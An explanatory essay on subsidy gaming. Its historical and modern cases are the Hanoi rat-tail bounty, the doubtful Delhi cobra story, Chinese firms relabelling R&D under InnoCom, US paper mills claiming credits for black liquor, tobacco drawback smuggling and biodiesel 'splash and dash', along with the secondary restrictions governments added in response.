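# Gaming of subsidies tied to measurable criteria, and the restrictions governments add in response

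## What governments pay for and what they want

A subsidy is a government payment or tax break meant to get people to do more of something. Governments have subsidised exports, factories, home insulation, research and the killing of pests. In most of these cases, officials cannot see the result they care about when they have to pay, so they tie payment to something they can see. The *goal* is what the government wants from the subsidy, such as new research or lower emissions. The *criterion* is the observable fact that triggers payment, such as reported spending or a ship's tonnage. *Gaming* means meeting the criterion in a way that does not serve the goal, whether or not it is legal.

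Subsidies take several forms, and the form affects who has a reason to check claims. A bounty is a fixed sum for each unit produced or handed in. A drawback refunds duty a merchant has paid, usually when the merchant exports the goods. For example, a refiner who paid duty on raw sugar gets the money back when shipping refined sugar abroad. A tax credit cuts the claimant's tax bill, often by a percentage of some kind of spending, and because the claim is a line on a tax return, an official may never examine it. A voucher goes to the user, who spends it with a supplier, and the supplier redeems it with the government. With a tradable credit, the government issues a certificate for each unit of qualifying output, such as a megawatt-hour of wind power, and requires other firms to buy certificates, so those firms and their customers pay instead of the treasury. A customs officer can check a drawback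 claim by opening a barrel on the quay, but a firm that buys tradable credits needs certificates that will satisfy the regulator and may not care much whether they reflect real output.

A government may be unable to pay for the goal itself because nobody can observe it. Whether a piece of research is really new, for example, may be clear only to a few specialists, and they may be wrong. Results may also come too late, as when a power plant built this year cuts emissions over the next thirty. Legislators with different ideas of "innovation" can still agree to refund a tenth of what firms pay their scientists. With a fixed criterion, claimants also know in advance what they will get, and officials have less room to favour their friends. But the criterion may be only loosely related to the goal, as with Britain's eighteenth-century herring bounty, which paid by the size of the boat.

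### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, then the capital of French Indochina, were trying to keep bubonic plague out of the city. Scientists had recently discovered that rat fleas spread the disease, and rats had infested the new sewers under the French quarter and were coming up through the toilets. The historian Michael Vann found the records of what followed in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence, and most accounts in English are based on his work.

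According to Vann's *Confessions of a Rogue Historian*, the city first told its own workers to kill the rats, but they soon refused. It then offered a bounty for every dead rat brought to city hall. Hundreds of corpses arrived, possibly carrying infected fleas, so officials announced that they wanted only the tails. People brought in thousands of tails, but in July an official saw a live rat with no tail in the suburbs. People were catching rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Investigators also found rat farms and a smuggling network that brought rats to Hanoi from across the region, and the administration abandoned the scheme. It fell back on quarantines, burning victims' homes, and seizing bodies, which the Vietnamese population bitterly resented. Plague still broke out, and Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the deaths in a 1906 outbreak at 263 or more.

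The bounty was small: Vann puts it at about a penny a tail in Marc Jason Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) and at "a few cents" in Ivan Franceschini's interview, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. Unintended Consequences' blog post *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, which draws on Vann's original article, reports that rat catchers' pay rose from one cent to two in 1902 and reached four by 1904. If that is right, the city was still paying per rat two years after the tail scheme collapsed.

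The best evidence for this episode is a dossier on the "destruction of animals in the city", which holds 100 to 120 printed sheets of daily kills by district from the spring of 1902 to July. Vann and Clarke reproduce a document with that title, by the city's police commissioner, in their graphic history of the episode. The totals start in the hundreds, climb into the thousands and fall to zero on the last sheet. But Vann told Gilbert that the dossier contains almost nothing about policy. He pieced together the account of the bounty, the farms and the smuggling over years from other material, including memoirs and medical records.

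Published accounts also disagree about the highest daily figure, 20,114 rats on 12 June. According to a 2012 broadcast of the radio programme Freakonomics, hired exterminators killed these rats before the city offered the public a reward. According to Vann's later summary, the figure counts tails that people handed in for the reward. If the broadcast is right, the most quoted number in the story has nothing to do with gaming. Even if the summary is right, a count of tails could not show how many came from farmed or smuggled rats.

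Officials switched from paying for whole rats to paying for tails because a heap of plague rats at city hall was itself a danger. Under the original rule, a claimant had to kill a rat to collect the bounty. The switch made a live rat worth more than a dead one, because it could breed and so produce more tails. People could have profited from farming and smuggling rats under either rule.

### The cobra story

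A more famous story of the same kind, from British India, may never have happened. Ayesha Le Breton found little evidence for it in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024), as did Bibek Debroy, who called it apocryphal in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019). In the story, the colonial government was worried about cobras in Delhi and paid for dead ones, so people bred cobras to collect the money. When the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. Le Breton notes that the German economist Horst Siebert coined the phrase "cobra effect" from this story in 2001.

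Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, has since searched newspapers, government proceedings and a naturalists' journal from the period for its paper *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. It found early rumours of breeding, but no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. In 1872 the Madras government began paying two annas (an eighth of a rupee) for each venomous snake. Claims rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and that May the government halved the rate and limited it to cobras. In September the *Morning Advertiser* mentioned an allegation that people had been breeding cobras for the money. The writer doubted it, because the scrubland seemed to hold as many snakes as anyone could want to catch. In 1877 officials in Bombay declined to raise their rewards for snakes because this would "put a premium on breeding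 them", though they cited no case.

Ten years later the Bombay government asked the local natural history society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson replied in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* that this was "highly improbable", since nobody was known to have bred cobras in captivity. Phipson thought the rumour came from villagers who collected wild snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched.

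Some later evidence points the other way. A traveller's account from the early 1900s, which Explorion reproduces as *About Snakes and Tigers*, says officials discovered in 1901–02 that "enterprising persons" were breeding snakes for the reward, and from then on required proof that each snake had been wild. The traveller attributes a drop in total rewards to this discovery, but they fell by less than 8 percent, from an average of about $36,000 a year to $33,270, and the account names no place or culprit. In 1907 a member of the British Parliament alleged that snake charmers bred snakes for the bounty. According to Hansard (1907), the official record of debates, the minister did not address the allegation and answered that snake rewards throughout India seldom cost more than £200 a year.

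Someone may have bred snakes for money, but none of these sources mentions Delhi or a release of snakes. The textbook version, which includes both, has no known contemporary source, so Hanoi is the better example.

### Additionality

Even an honest bounty can be a poor bargain, because it also pays for things that people would have done without it. *Additionality* is the part of the subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose that producers would have made 100 units of something anyway, and that a payment of 10 dollars a unit brings 20 more. The government cannot tell the new units from the old, so it pays for all 120 and spends 1,200 dollars. It has bought 20 units that it would not otherwise have had, at 60 dollars each. In general, if *s* is the payment per unit, *B* the number of units that people would have made anyway and *A* the number of additional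 ones, then

cost per additional unit = *s* × (*B* + *A*) / *A*.

The 60 dollars is a cost to the treasury. Most of it is a transfer from taxpayers to producers rather than a loss to society, though raising the tax has its own costs. It is still the right figure for comparing the subsidy with other uses of the same budget. Gaming increases this figure. If claimants also submit 30 units that do nothing for the goal, the government pays for 150, and each useful new unit costs 75 dollars.

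*B* is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened without the payment. Officials can at best compare places, periods or rates. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), drawing on the India Office records, describes how one official compared rates in Bangalore in 1873. Edward Nicholson, a doctor running a trial of cobra rewards, first paid eight annas a snake, and villagers brought in bags of up to 20 at a time. When he cut the rate to three annas, the supply fell sharply, so the higher rate had clearly bought additional dead cobras.

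Nicholson nevertheless advised against the scheme. The report argued that if the reward was low, people would not kill enough cobras to matter. If it was high, they would bring in cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them, and the government would spend without limit while Bangalore had nearly as many cobras as ever. A cobra brought from another district is additional in the narrow sense that nobody would have brought it without the reward, and so is a rat raised on a farm. The formula is meaningful only if *A* counts just the new units that serve the goal.

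### Windfalls, gaming and fraud

People respond to a subsidy in four ways, often all under the same scheme. Some do what the government hoped, like a Hanoi labourer who goes into the sewers to hunt rats for a one-cent bounty. Others collect a windfall, which is payment for something they would have done anyway, like a cook who kills a rat in the kitchen and now takes its tail to the police station. A windfall costs the government money but doesn't involve misusing the rule. A third group games the rule legally, meeting the criterion without advancing the goal. For example, someone who cuts off a rat's tail and frees the rat has broken no law if the rule requires only a tail. The fourth response is fraud, which is gaming that relies on a false statement and breaks the law.

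The line between the last two often depends on what the government requires claimants to state. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, offered $40 for the tail of each wild pig killed on its land. Hunters had to submit each tail with a sheet stating where they had killed the pig. Robert Holtfreter, a researcher monitoring the programme, told Freakonomics that some hunters claimed on their sheets to have killed 30 pigs in places that could not have held that many, including a sandy hill the army used for driving tanks. A nearby meat processor described callers who wanted to buy spare tails. Most people on the post doubted that the cheating was widespread, and the wildlife office had no record of any. But the sheet changed the legal position of anyone who cheated, because a hunter with a bought tail had to lie about its origin rather than just keep quiet.

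Gaming takes three main forms. *Relabelling* is giving existing activity the name that the subsidy rewards, as when a firm books routine engineering as research. It resembles a windfall in that the claimant carries on as before, but a windfall claimant was already doing what the government meant to pay for. *Re-routing* is passing goods, ownership or transactions through a point that qualifies, without changing their final use. The smugglers who supplied Hanoi with rats from the rest of Tonkin did something close to this, and the cobra dealers whom Nicholson foresaw would have too. *Sham compliance* is doing or making something only because it is counted, and the rat farm is an almost pure case.

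Governments usually respond to gaming of a subsidy's original criterion by adding a condition to stop it, called a *secondary restriction*. Fort Benning's sheet was one, and a rule requiring claimants to prove their snakes had been wild would be another. People argue about these conditions because they cost something to meet and enforce, and honest claimants bear part of that cost.

### Goodhart's law

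Goodhart's law often comes up in discussions of gaming. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The usual wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In Hanoi, a severed tail became weaker evidence of a dead rat once the government paid for tails.

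The law is not limited to gaming, since a measure can fail without any trickery, as the pigs at Fort Benning show. A study quoted in Unintended Consequences found that hunters killed 1,138 pigs there between June 2007 and February 2008, at a cost to the post of $57,296, or about $50 a pig. Over the same period, pig density in the two study areas rose by between 23 and 130 percent. Bought tails might account for some of the mismatch. The researchers attributed it to hunters putting out food to attract pigs, which fed the survivors well and helped them breed, and preferring large animals to the ones that mattered most for population growth. The end of a drought probably also contributed to the increase.

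A hunter who baited a clearing, shot a big boar and handed in its tail had done exactly what the army asked. Stricter proof of where each tail came from would have caught people who bought tails from butchers, but it would not have stopped the baiting. The army could only stop that by changing what it paid for or by no longer handing out the bait, which was food from its own cafeterias.

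## Relabelling existing activity

When a government subsidises a category such as research or renewable fuel, what qualifies usually depends on an accounting rule or a legal definition, which officials wrote without knowing everyone who might claim. Firms whose activity falls just outside the definition compare the subsidy with the cost of qualifying, which may be only a few hours of an accountant's time or a small change to a production process. If the subsidy is larger, they make the change and carry on much as before. Total reported activity then rises just as it would if the subsidy had worked, so officials cannot tell from the figures whether it has.

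Firms can easily relabel other work as research because the same engineers may design new products and repair old machines, and only the firm knows how they divide their time. Britain's research tax relief faces this problem, and a tax credit for AI safety research would too. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax returns of Chinese manufacturers to find out how much relabelling occurs.

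### China's InnoCom programme

China's InnoCom programme sets a corporate income tax rate of 15 percent for firms that the government certifies as high-tech. The main criterion is research intensity, meaning reported spending on research and development (R&D) divided by sales. Before 2008 every firm had to reach 5 percent. Domestic firms that fell short paid 33 percent tax, while foreign-owned firms had little reason to apply because they already paid between 15 and 24 percent. A reform in 2008 set a common tax rate of 25 percent and made the research intensity threshold depend on sales: 6 percent for firms with under 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with up to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms.

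A threshold of this kind is called a *notch*. The payment jumps at the threshold, so a small change in the criterion can bring a large gain. For example, a firm with sales of 300 million yuan and profit of 24 million might spend 7.5 million, or 2.5 percent of sales, on research. It would need another 1.5 million of research spending to reach 3 percent. Crossing that threshold would cut its tax rate from 25 to 15 percent and its tax bill from 6 million to 3.6 million, a saving of 2.4 million.

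The firm could spend another 1.5 million on real research. Its profit would fall to 22.5 million, but after tax at 15 percent it would keep 19.1 million instead of 18 million, even if the research produced nothing. If it instead books 1.5 million of its existing office costs as research, its profit stays at 24 million and it keeps 20.4 million.

Chinese accounting rules make it easy to relabel other expenses as R&D, because they treat R&D as a subcategory of administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. At the median firm, administrative expenses came to 5.8 percent of sales. At that rate, a firm with sales of 300 million yuan would have about 17 million yuan in administrative expenses, which leaves plenty to relabel. Inventing expenses is harder, since the tax authority keeps invoices for transactions between firms.

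Chen and colleagues used tax returns from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 firms a year, of which 8 percent reported any research. If the tax cut made no difference, the number of firms should change smoothly as research intensity rises. In the 2011 returns it jumps at 3, 4 and 6 percent, and firms of each size cluster only at their own threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. In 2006 and 2007, under the old rules, firms bunched only at 5 percent. Large foreign-owned firms did not bunch before the reform, but they bunched at 3 percent after losing their low rates. The tax cut very probably caused these changes.

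To estimate how much reported research the notch added, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the firms too far from the threshold to respond to it. They used the curve to estimate what firms nearer the threshold would have reported without the tax cut. They then checked whether the rest of administrative expenses dropped at firms that reached the threshold. Moving entries from one line to another would cause a drop, since a firm that does more research has no particular reason to spend less on travel and office staff.

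| Annual sales (yuan) | Research threshold after 2008 | Increase in reported research among firms near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% of sales | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% of sales | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million | 3% of sales | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

For large firms, the drop equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. It disappeared when the researchers tested firms of one size against the threshold for another. They also found no sign that firms were understating their sales, which would have raised their research intensity, or relabelling costs from outside the administrative category as research.

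The drop does not prove that firms made false entries. A firm might actually have cut its office budget to pay for research, or it might have started keeping better accounts once research became valuable and found research spending it had previously missed. Chen and colleagues repeated their estimates assuming that a quarter of the drop came from honest changes like these, and their other results were almost the same. This test does not rule out the possibility that honest changes caused most of the drop.

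### How much of the research was real

The firms that joined InnoCom chose to do so, and they differed from those that stayed out, so the drop in expenses does not translate directly into a share of research that firms relabelled. To estimate that share, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm decides whether to aim for the threshold and, if it does, how much of its reported research will be real. Real research makes the firm more productive later, but firms with few good projects find it expensive to expand. Relabelling avoids that expense and brings a risk of punishment. If δ is the relabelled share of reported research, the expected cost for each yuan reported is

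(e^(ηδ) − 1) / η,

where η, which the researchers estimate at about 6.8, determines how fast the cost climbs. At that value, relabelling 40 percent of reported research costs about 14 times as much as relabelling 10 percent, so a small exaggeration is cheap and a big one seldom pays. The researchers chose the parameters so that 30,000 simulated firms would reproduce the bunching, the drop in expenses and the productivity differences among real large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the research.

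"Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China" studies a tax cut for firms whose research spending reaches a threshold. It estimates that relabelling accounted for an average of 24.2 percent of reported research among firms that the tax cut drew up to the threshold. The estimate leaves out firms that stayed below it because, in the model, they gain nothing by misreporting. The relabelled share was 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and the firms with the fewest good projects relabelled the most. The firms drawn up to the threshold also did more real research, with a median increase of 16.4 percent.

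Doubling real research raised a firm's productivity (its output from given inputs) by about 9 percent, within the range of 2 to 17 percent that earlier studies had found, mostly in rich countries. Research in China had seemed to have a low return. Chen and colleagues attribute this to relabelling. Reported research included some spending on travel and office furniture, so dividing the gains by the reported total understated the return on real research.

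InnoCom also required college graduates to make up 30 percent of a firm's workforce and research staff 10 percent, and 60 percent of its sales to come from high-tech products. Chen and colleagues describe these conditions as easy to influence, particularly the classification of products as high-tech, and tax officials could hardly verify who had a degree. Firms still had to spend money to meet the conditions. Between 50 and 64 percent of the large firms that could have joined did not, and those that did spent an average of 4.4 percent of their expected profit on certification.

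That figure combines the cost of these conditions with that of paperwork and registration, so it does not show how much each contributed. The study also found almost no relationship between a firm's productivity and its cost of certification, so the conditions kept firms out without favouring the ones most likely to use the money well.

### Notches and ordinary tax credits

Economists usually advise against notches, where crossing a threshold takes a firm from no benefit to the full benefit. A firm far below the threshold has no reason to do more research than before. The common alternative is a credit that pays a fixed share of each extra yuan spent on research. Chen and colleagues simulated a credit modelled on the American system, worth 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. They set the base at what each firm would have spent anyway.

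If firms report honestly, the credit wins easily. Each additional yuan of research costs the government about 0.15 yuan in tax, against about 2.5 under InnoCom, which cuts the tax on a firm's whole profit. But if firms relabel, the cost under the credit becomes

(1 − *t*) × *τ* × [1 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *D* / (*D* − *D*₀)],

where *t* is the tax rate, *τ* the rate of the credit, *δ* the relabelled share of reported research, *D* the real research that a firm does with the credit and *D*₀ what it would have done without it. The last fraction gets very large when the credit brings in little new research, because a firm can pad its old research as well as its new research and all of the padding counts as an increase. With a relabelled share of 24 percent, the simulation puts the cost at 4.13 yuan. For the formula to give a figure that high, new research can be only about 1 percent of the total.

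The argument for the notch is that it leaves fewer firms to audit. A firm has to apply to InnoCom and undergo a special audit. Since 2008 the science ministry, the finance ministry and the national tax bureau have certified firms jointly; before that, the local science ministry did it alone. Under a general credit, the tax authority would have to monitor every firm that claimed it, so the same inspectors would cover many more returns and each firm could relabel with less risk of being caught.

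It is uncertain how much less firms would relabel under the credit. Chen and colleagues took the 24 percent figure from InnoCom, not from firms claiming such a credit. When they instead kept the risk of punishment as high as it was under InnoCom, their simulated firms did not relabel under the credit, since there was much less to gain. In the example above, relabelling 1.5 million yuan is worth 2.4 million at the notch but at most 300,000 under a 20 percent credit. The two policies cost the same when firms relabel about 14 percent of what they report. A government that can keep relabelling below that level should prefer the credit, though it may have to pay for more inspectors. But the simulation makes the credit look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that officials know exactly what each firm would have spent anyway.

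A more generous notch also leads firms to relabel more. With the threshold at 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. Lowering the threshold brings in firms with worse projects.

Whether China gained overall depends on spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. With no spillovers, InnoCom reduces welfare by 0.14 percent, and nearly all of the loss is money that firms spent on certification and relabelling. The programme breaks even if a doubling of research by all research firms would raise every firm's productivity by 6.9 percent through spillovers. Other studies put that effect at around 20 percent, and at that level InnoCom raises welfare by 0.27 percent. The programme may well have been worth having despite the relabelling, unless spillovers between Chinese firms are much weaker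 than those studies suggest.

### Black liquor

InnoCom firms reclassified other expenses as R&D. Around the same time, American paper companies made a fuel that they had burned for decades meet the legal definition of a subsidised fuel.

In 2005 Congress created a tax credit of 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel that a firm blended with an ordinary taxed fuel such as diesel. As the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit* explains, the blend needed only 0.1 percent ordinary fuel and did not have to be used in a vehicle, and firms could claim the credit without limit. If the credit exceeded the fuel tax a firm owed, the government paid the difference in cash.

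The definition of alternative fuel included "liquid hydrocarbons" from biomass, meaning plant and animal matter. Strictly speaking, a hydrocarbon contains only hydrogen and carbon, and firms asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, whether liquids that also contain oxygen counted. The IRS said in *Alternative fuel; definition of liquid hydrocarbon* (2007) that they did. That December, the U.S. Congress confirmed this in the *Tax Technical Corrections Act of 2007* by retroactively replacing "hydrocarbons" with "fuel". The purpose seems to have been modest, since the only example in the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Tax Technical Corrections Act of 2007* (2007) is fish oil.

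IRS guidance from 2006 already covered a blend that a firm burned in a furnace for heat. ProPublica later reported that the 2007 amendment had opened the credit to fuel that firms burned outside vehicles, but the amendment contains no such provision.

Most paper mills cook wood chips in chemicals to separate out the cellulose fibres for paper. The leftover liquid, black liquor, contains much of the rest of the wood. Mills have used it for power since the 1930s, according to The Nation's *Pulp Nonfiction*, and did not need diesel or a subsidy to do it. In late 2008 some began adding diesel, which made the liquor a blend that qualified for a subsidy. At the minimum of 0.1 percent diesel, a mill earned $499.50 for mixing one gallon of diesel with 999 gallons of black liquor.

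In the IRS's *Black Liquor; Calculating the Claim* (2010), government lawyers allowed the credit on the whole volume of the concentrated liquor, although they noted that about 40 percent of it was water and some of the rest did not burn, because mills recovered and reused more than 95 percent of the inorganic chemicals. One of their reasons for allowing the full credit was that the federal tax on coal also applied to the moisture in the coal.

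International Paper received $71.6 million from the credit for a single month, after losing $452 million in the last quarter of 2008. Congress had expected the credit to cost $61 million. AP reported that figure as a forecast for a year, and The Nation as a forecast for a three-month extension. Martin (2012), in *Some Paper Companies*, counted 19 companies that had disclosed more than $6.4 billion in credits for 2008 and 2009. Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013) puts the total at about $9 billion, including an allowance for private firms. The disclosed credits were about 26 times the expected annual cost if the forecast was for three months, and more than 100 times if it was for a year.

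The companies argued that they were using the credit as intended. An International Paper executive told The Nation that it was supposed to encourage green fuel, and a spokesman for AbitibiBowater told AP that the government should reward firms for already using renewable energy. On this view, the money was a windfall. But a committee staffer told The Nation that the Senate had meant the credit mainly for transport fuel, which would make the companies' use of it relabelling.

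The mills would have burned the liquor without the credit, so additionality was close to zero either way. With *B* large and *A* close to zero in the formula for cost per additional unit, the cost of each additional gallon of renewable fuel had no meaningful upper limit. The added diesel also slightly increased fossil fuel use.

The president of the United Steelworkers told lawmakers that 25 mills had closed in two years and that the credit was the main reason some others were still open. If so, the credit helped rescue an industry in recession, though Congress had not decided to fund a rescue and did not choose which mills to save. The credit also gave American mills an advantage over foreign ones. Canadian companies said it cut their American rivals' production costs by as much as 60 percent, while an analyst quoted in IISD's *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills*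 put the figure nearer 40.

In 2009 the staff of the Senate Finance Committee drafted a bill to exclude any fuel derived from making paper or pulp from the credit. The union opposed the bill, and the credit stayed in place until it expired at the end of the year. When Congress later revived the alternative fuel credits for 2010, it excluded these fuels.

### The second credit

By then the companies had found another credit, which Congress had created in 2008. It was worth $1.01 a gallon for cellulosic biofuel, a liquid fuel made from wood, grasses and other fibrous plant matter, and it did not require any diesel. But the fuel had to meet the registration requirements of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, and nobody had registered black liquor as a motor fuel.

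IRS lawyers concluded in *Cellulosic Biofuel and "Black Liquor" Producers* (2010) that black liquor met this requirement and so qualified for the biofuel credit. They reasoned that the EPA requires registration only for motor vehicle fuels, that black liquor cannot in practice power a motor vehicle, and that a fuel that does not need registering "meets" the requirements. They acknowledged that a congressional report on the credit had said the EPA must approve the fuel. But the credit covered any business use of a fuel, so limiting it to registered motor fuels might have contradicted the statute, and the IRS had already proposed the same reading of identical words in the biodiesel credit.

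The ruling, dated June 2010, applied only to liquor that mills had sold or used before that year. In March, before the IRS had decided whether black liquor qualified, Congress had excluded later fuel that contained a lot of water, sediment or ash. The exclusion was in the same package of laws as President Obama's health reform, and ProPublica reported that it offset about $25 billion of the reform's cost over ten years.

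A company could not claim both credits on the same gallon. The 50-cent credit came in cash, while the $1.01 credit could only reduce income tax. A company with no profits to tax was better off with the cash. The Tax Adviser describes how a company that expected a large tax bill could return the 50 cents and claim the $1.01 instead. Natural Resources Canada found that firms were still making this swap in 2013, four years after burning the fuel.

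### False labels and true ones

An InnoCom firm that knowingly books a sales trip as research makes a false statement, which an auditor can in principle disprove by asking for the receipts. This is difficult in practice because much of the spending is partly for research and partly for other work. If a manager spends one day a week reviewing prototypes, part of the manager's salary is a research cost, and a firm that reports two days instead of one may not think of itself as lying. There is still a correct figure, and more auditing brings the reported one closer to it.

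Auditing would not have prevented the black liquor claims. An inspector at a mill would have found a liquid fuel derived from biomass, mixed with a little diesel and burned in a boiler to make power, just as the company had claimed. The fuel legally qualified, partly because IRS lawyers chose to read the law that way. They also had grounds to conclude the opposite, particularly on the EPA requirement.

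A tax authority can correct a false label and recover the money under existing law. But if the label is accurate and the authority has accepted it, usually only the legislature can change what qualifies, and by then the recipients have a lot to lose. Congress excluded black liquor from both credits from 2010 onwards but never took back the money for 2009. In early 2012, a Senate transport bill would have cancelled the remaining claims for the $1.01 credit, saving an estimated $2.8 billion. The Senate Finance Committee removed the provision before the bill passed, according to the trade blog Dead Tree Edition (2012).

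## Re-routing goods and transactions

The paper mills earned their credits with liquor that never left the site, but many other schemes set the criterion at one point in a chain, such as the border that goods cross, the owner of the equipment or the type of buyer. Officials choose such a point because they can monitor it, as goods are easier to check at a port's one customs house than in thousands of shops inland. A claimant can route a transaction through the qualifying point and then on to its original destination. Rules that deny clean-energy credits to foreign-owned firms depend on such a point, as would a subsidy for rented computing power that a company could claim by renting to its own affiliate.

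### Tobacco that came back

In the eighteenth century, British law required American tobacco to land in Britain first, even if it was going to a buyer elsewhere in Europe. Adam Smith wrote in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* that Britain taxed it at three times its original price. Few foreign customers would have paid that, so merchants could claim a refund of the duty, called a drawback, when they re-exported the tobacco. By Smith's figures, drawbacks on all goods came to £2,156,800 in the year to January 1755, about 43 percent of gross customs revenue.

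Sybil Jack's *Customs, Tobacco and Smuggling in South-Western Scotland* reconstructs the procedure for claiming the drawback from the letter books of customs officers. A merchant landing tobacco either paid the duty or gave a bond, a promise to pay that other people guaranteed. To re-export the tobacco, the merchant showed a certificate that it had come in legally. Officers weighed the barrels, and one of them stayed on board until the ship had cleared the port. Customs then owed the merchant the drawback.

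Suppose that a barrel of tobacco costs £10 before tax and that the duty is £30. It sells for £40 in Britain and £10 abroad. Leaving out freight and the ordinary trading profit, the merchant's accounts look like this:

| What the merchant does | Cost with duty | Refund | Sale price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells in Britain | £40 | none | £40 | £0 |
| Exports and sells abroad | £40 | £30 | £10 | £0 |
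| Exports, lands it again secretly and sells in Britain | £40 | £30 | £40 | £30 |

The smuggler's whole gain is the refunded duty. A full refund makes the tobacco untaxed while it is still near the coast, and £30 a barrel is enough to hire many boatmen to bring it back ashore. Refunding only half the duty would cut the smuggler's gain to £15 a barrel, but an honest exporter would then lose £15 on each one.

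Smith wrote that merchants' goods were sometimes "clandestinely relanded" soon after leaving port, and thought this worse for the revenue than any other smuggling. Officers also suspected some merchants of exporting the same tobacco twice and of padding the barrels with peat and stones to raise the refund.

Extracts from a 1733 official report, in Priaulx Library's *Irish smuggling* (2022), describe how hard these frauds were to punish. In June 1732 an informant told the customs commissioners that 10,403 pounds of tobacco, shipped from Liverpool for Guernsey, had gone ashore in Ireland. The drawback was £228, or a little over five pence per pound of tobacco. The commissioners sued the exporter for that sum plus a penalty of twice as much, but the witness withdrew and the case collapsed.

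A merchant who kept £228 if he succeeded and lost £456 if convicted would break even at a one-in-three chance of conviction, before counting the cost of the voyage or the loss of the tobacco. The real chance was probably much lower, because officers often knew who the smugglers were but could seldom prove it.

The commissioners had more leverage before they paid a drawback. In April 1732 they learned that a ship cleared from Liverpool for Bilbao had turned up off the Irish coast with only part of its tobacco. They had too little evidence for a forfeiture, but they withheld the drawback while they looked for more evidence.

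The House of Lords ruled on relanding in *Walter Grosset v Thomas Ogilvy* (1753). Merchants in Leith had imported tobacco, paid the duty, and recovered all of it by exporting the tobacco under a certificate that it was going abroad. Once the ship was at sea, someone secretly landed the tobacco again. The Lords held that an earlier act of indemnity did not excuse this, and that the tobacco was forfeit and the penalties applied. According to his printed case, *In a writ of error from the Court of Exchequer in Scotland*, Grosset, the inspector-general of customs at Leith, sued for himself as well as for the king, so he probably stood to receive part of the penalties.

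Customs had meanwhile required merchants to export tobacco from the port where it had come in and to swear that it was the same tobacco. Merchants faced prosecution if they could not show within two years that bonded tobacco had been sold at home or re-exported. From 1751 nobody could carry more than 24 pounds of tobacco inland from a port without a certificate covering the duty, a rule that the *Customs Act 1783* recites. Parliament passed the *Tobacco Trade, etc. Act 1753* again to prevent "fraudulent Removal", and also to make things easier for "the fair Trader".

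The conditions created a lot of paperwork. Jack found that the customs board in Edinburgh was still checking the Ayr office's accounts for April 1767 in March 1770, which gave smugglers a head start of nearly three years. Certificates were also reliable only if the officers who signed them were honest, and by 1764 the board had dismissed Ayr's collector and surveyor for working with the smugglers.

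Nobody knows how much tobacco came back. Many of the complaints about Scottish fraud came from Liverpool, Bristol and Whitehaven, which competed with Glasgow for the trade. Ziegler (2024) argues in *Smuggling and the Customs Administration in Post-Union Scotland, c. 1707–24* that people in England overestimated the fraud.

### Splash and dash

From 2004, the United States gave firms a tax credit of one dollar for each gallon of biodiesel they blended with fossil fuel in the country. Biodiesel is a diesel substitute made from vegetable oil or animal fat. As with the credit for black liquor, a blend needed only 0.1 percent ordinary diesel to qualify. The law did not restrict where the biodiesel came from or where the blend was burned.

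*Splashing and Dashing Biodiesel* (Carriquiry and Babcock, 2008) gives the example of a tanker carrying 2.5 million gallons of biodiesel from Malaysia to Europe, a cargo worth $10 million at $4 a gallon. If the ship stops at an American port and takes on a little diesel, the blender collects a $2.5 million credit. The minimum is 2,500 gallons of diesel, which would cost about $10,000 at the same price. By the summer of 2008, the credit was large enough that tankers were carrying European biodiesel across the Atlantic and back.

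Carriquiry and Babcock estimate that the credit cost $1.28 billion between January 2007 and August 2008, assuming that firms claimed it on every gallon they made or imported. About $360 million went to fuel made abroad and $782 million to fuel burned in Europe, so at least $422 million must have supported American biodiesel sold to Europe. According to Transport Topics' *Congress Tackles ‘Splash-and-Dash’ Loophole Giving Tax Credit for Exported Biodiesel*, John Shadegg, a Republican congressman, put the loss at $300 million for 2007 and as much as $900 million for 2008. These figures are closer to the economists' total for all exports to Europe than to their total for foreign fuel.

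The practice was legal, though a spokeswoman for the National Biodiesel Board, the American producers' association, called it an "abuse" of Congress's intent. She told KPBS (2007) that Congress might let the whole credit lapse if the loophole stayed open. But American producers also earned the credit on their exports, and industry insiders told The Christian Science Monitor (*Biofuel boondoggle*) that this made the producers slow to press for a change.

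The House of Representatives voted three times to close the loophole, but the Senate did not. IISD's *The United States closes controversial 'splash and dash' biofuels subsidy loophole* reports that Congress ended the credit for fuel "produced outside the US for use as a fuel outside the US" in the bank rescue law of October 2008. The change applied retroactively from 15 May, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Breathing Room*.

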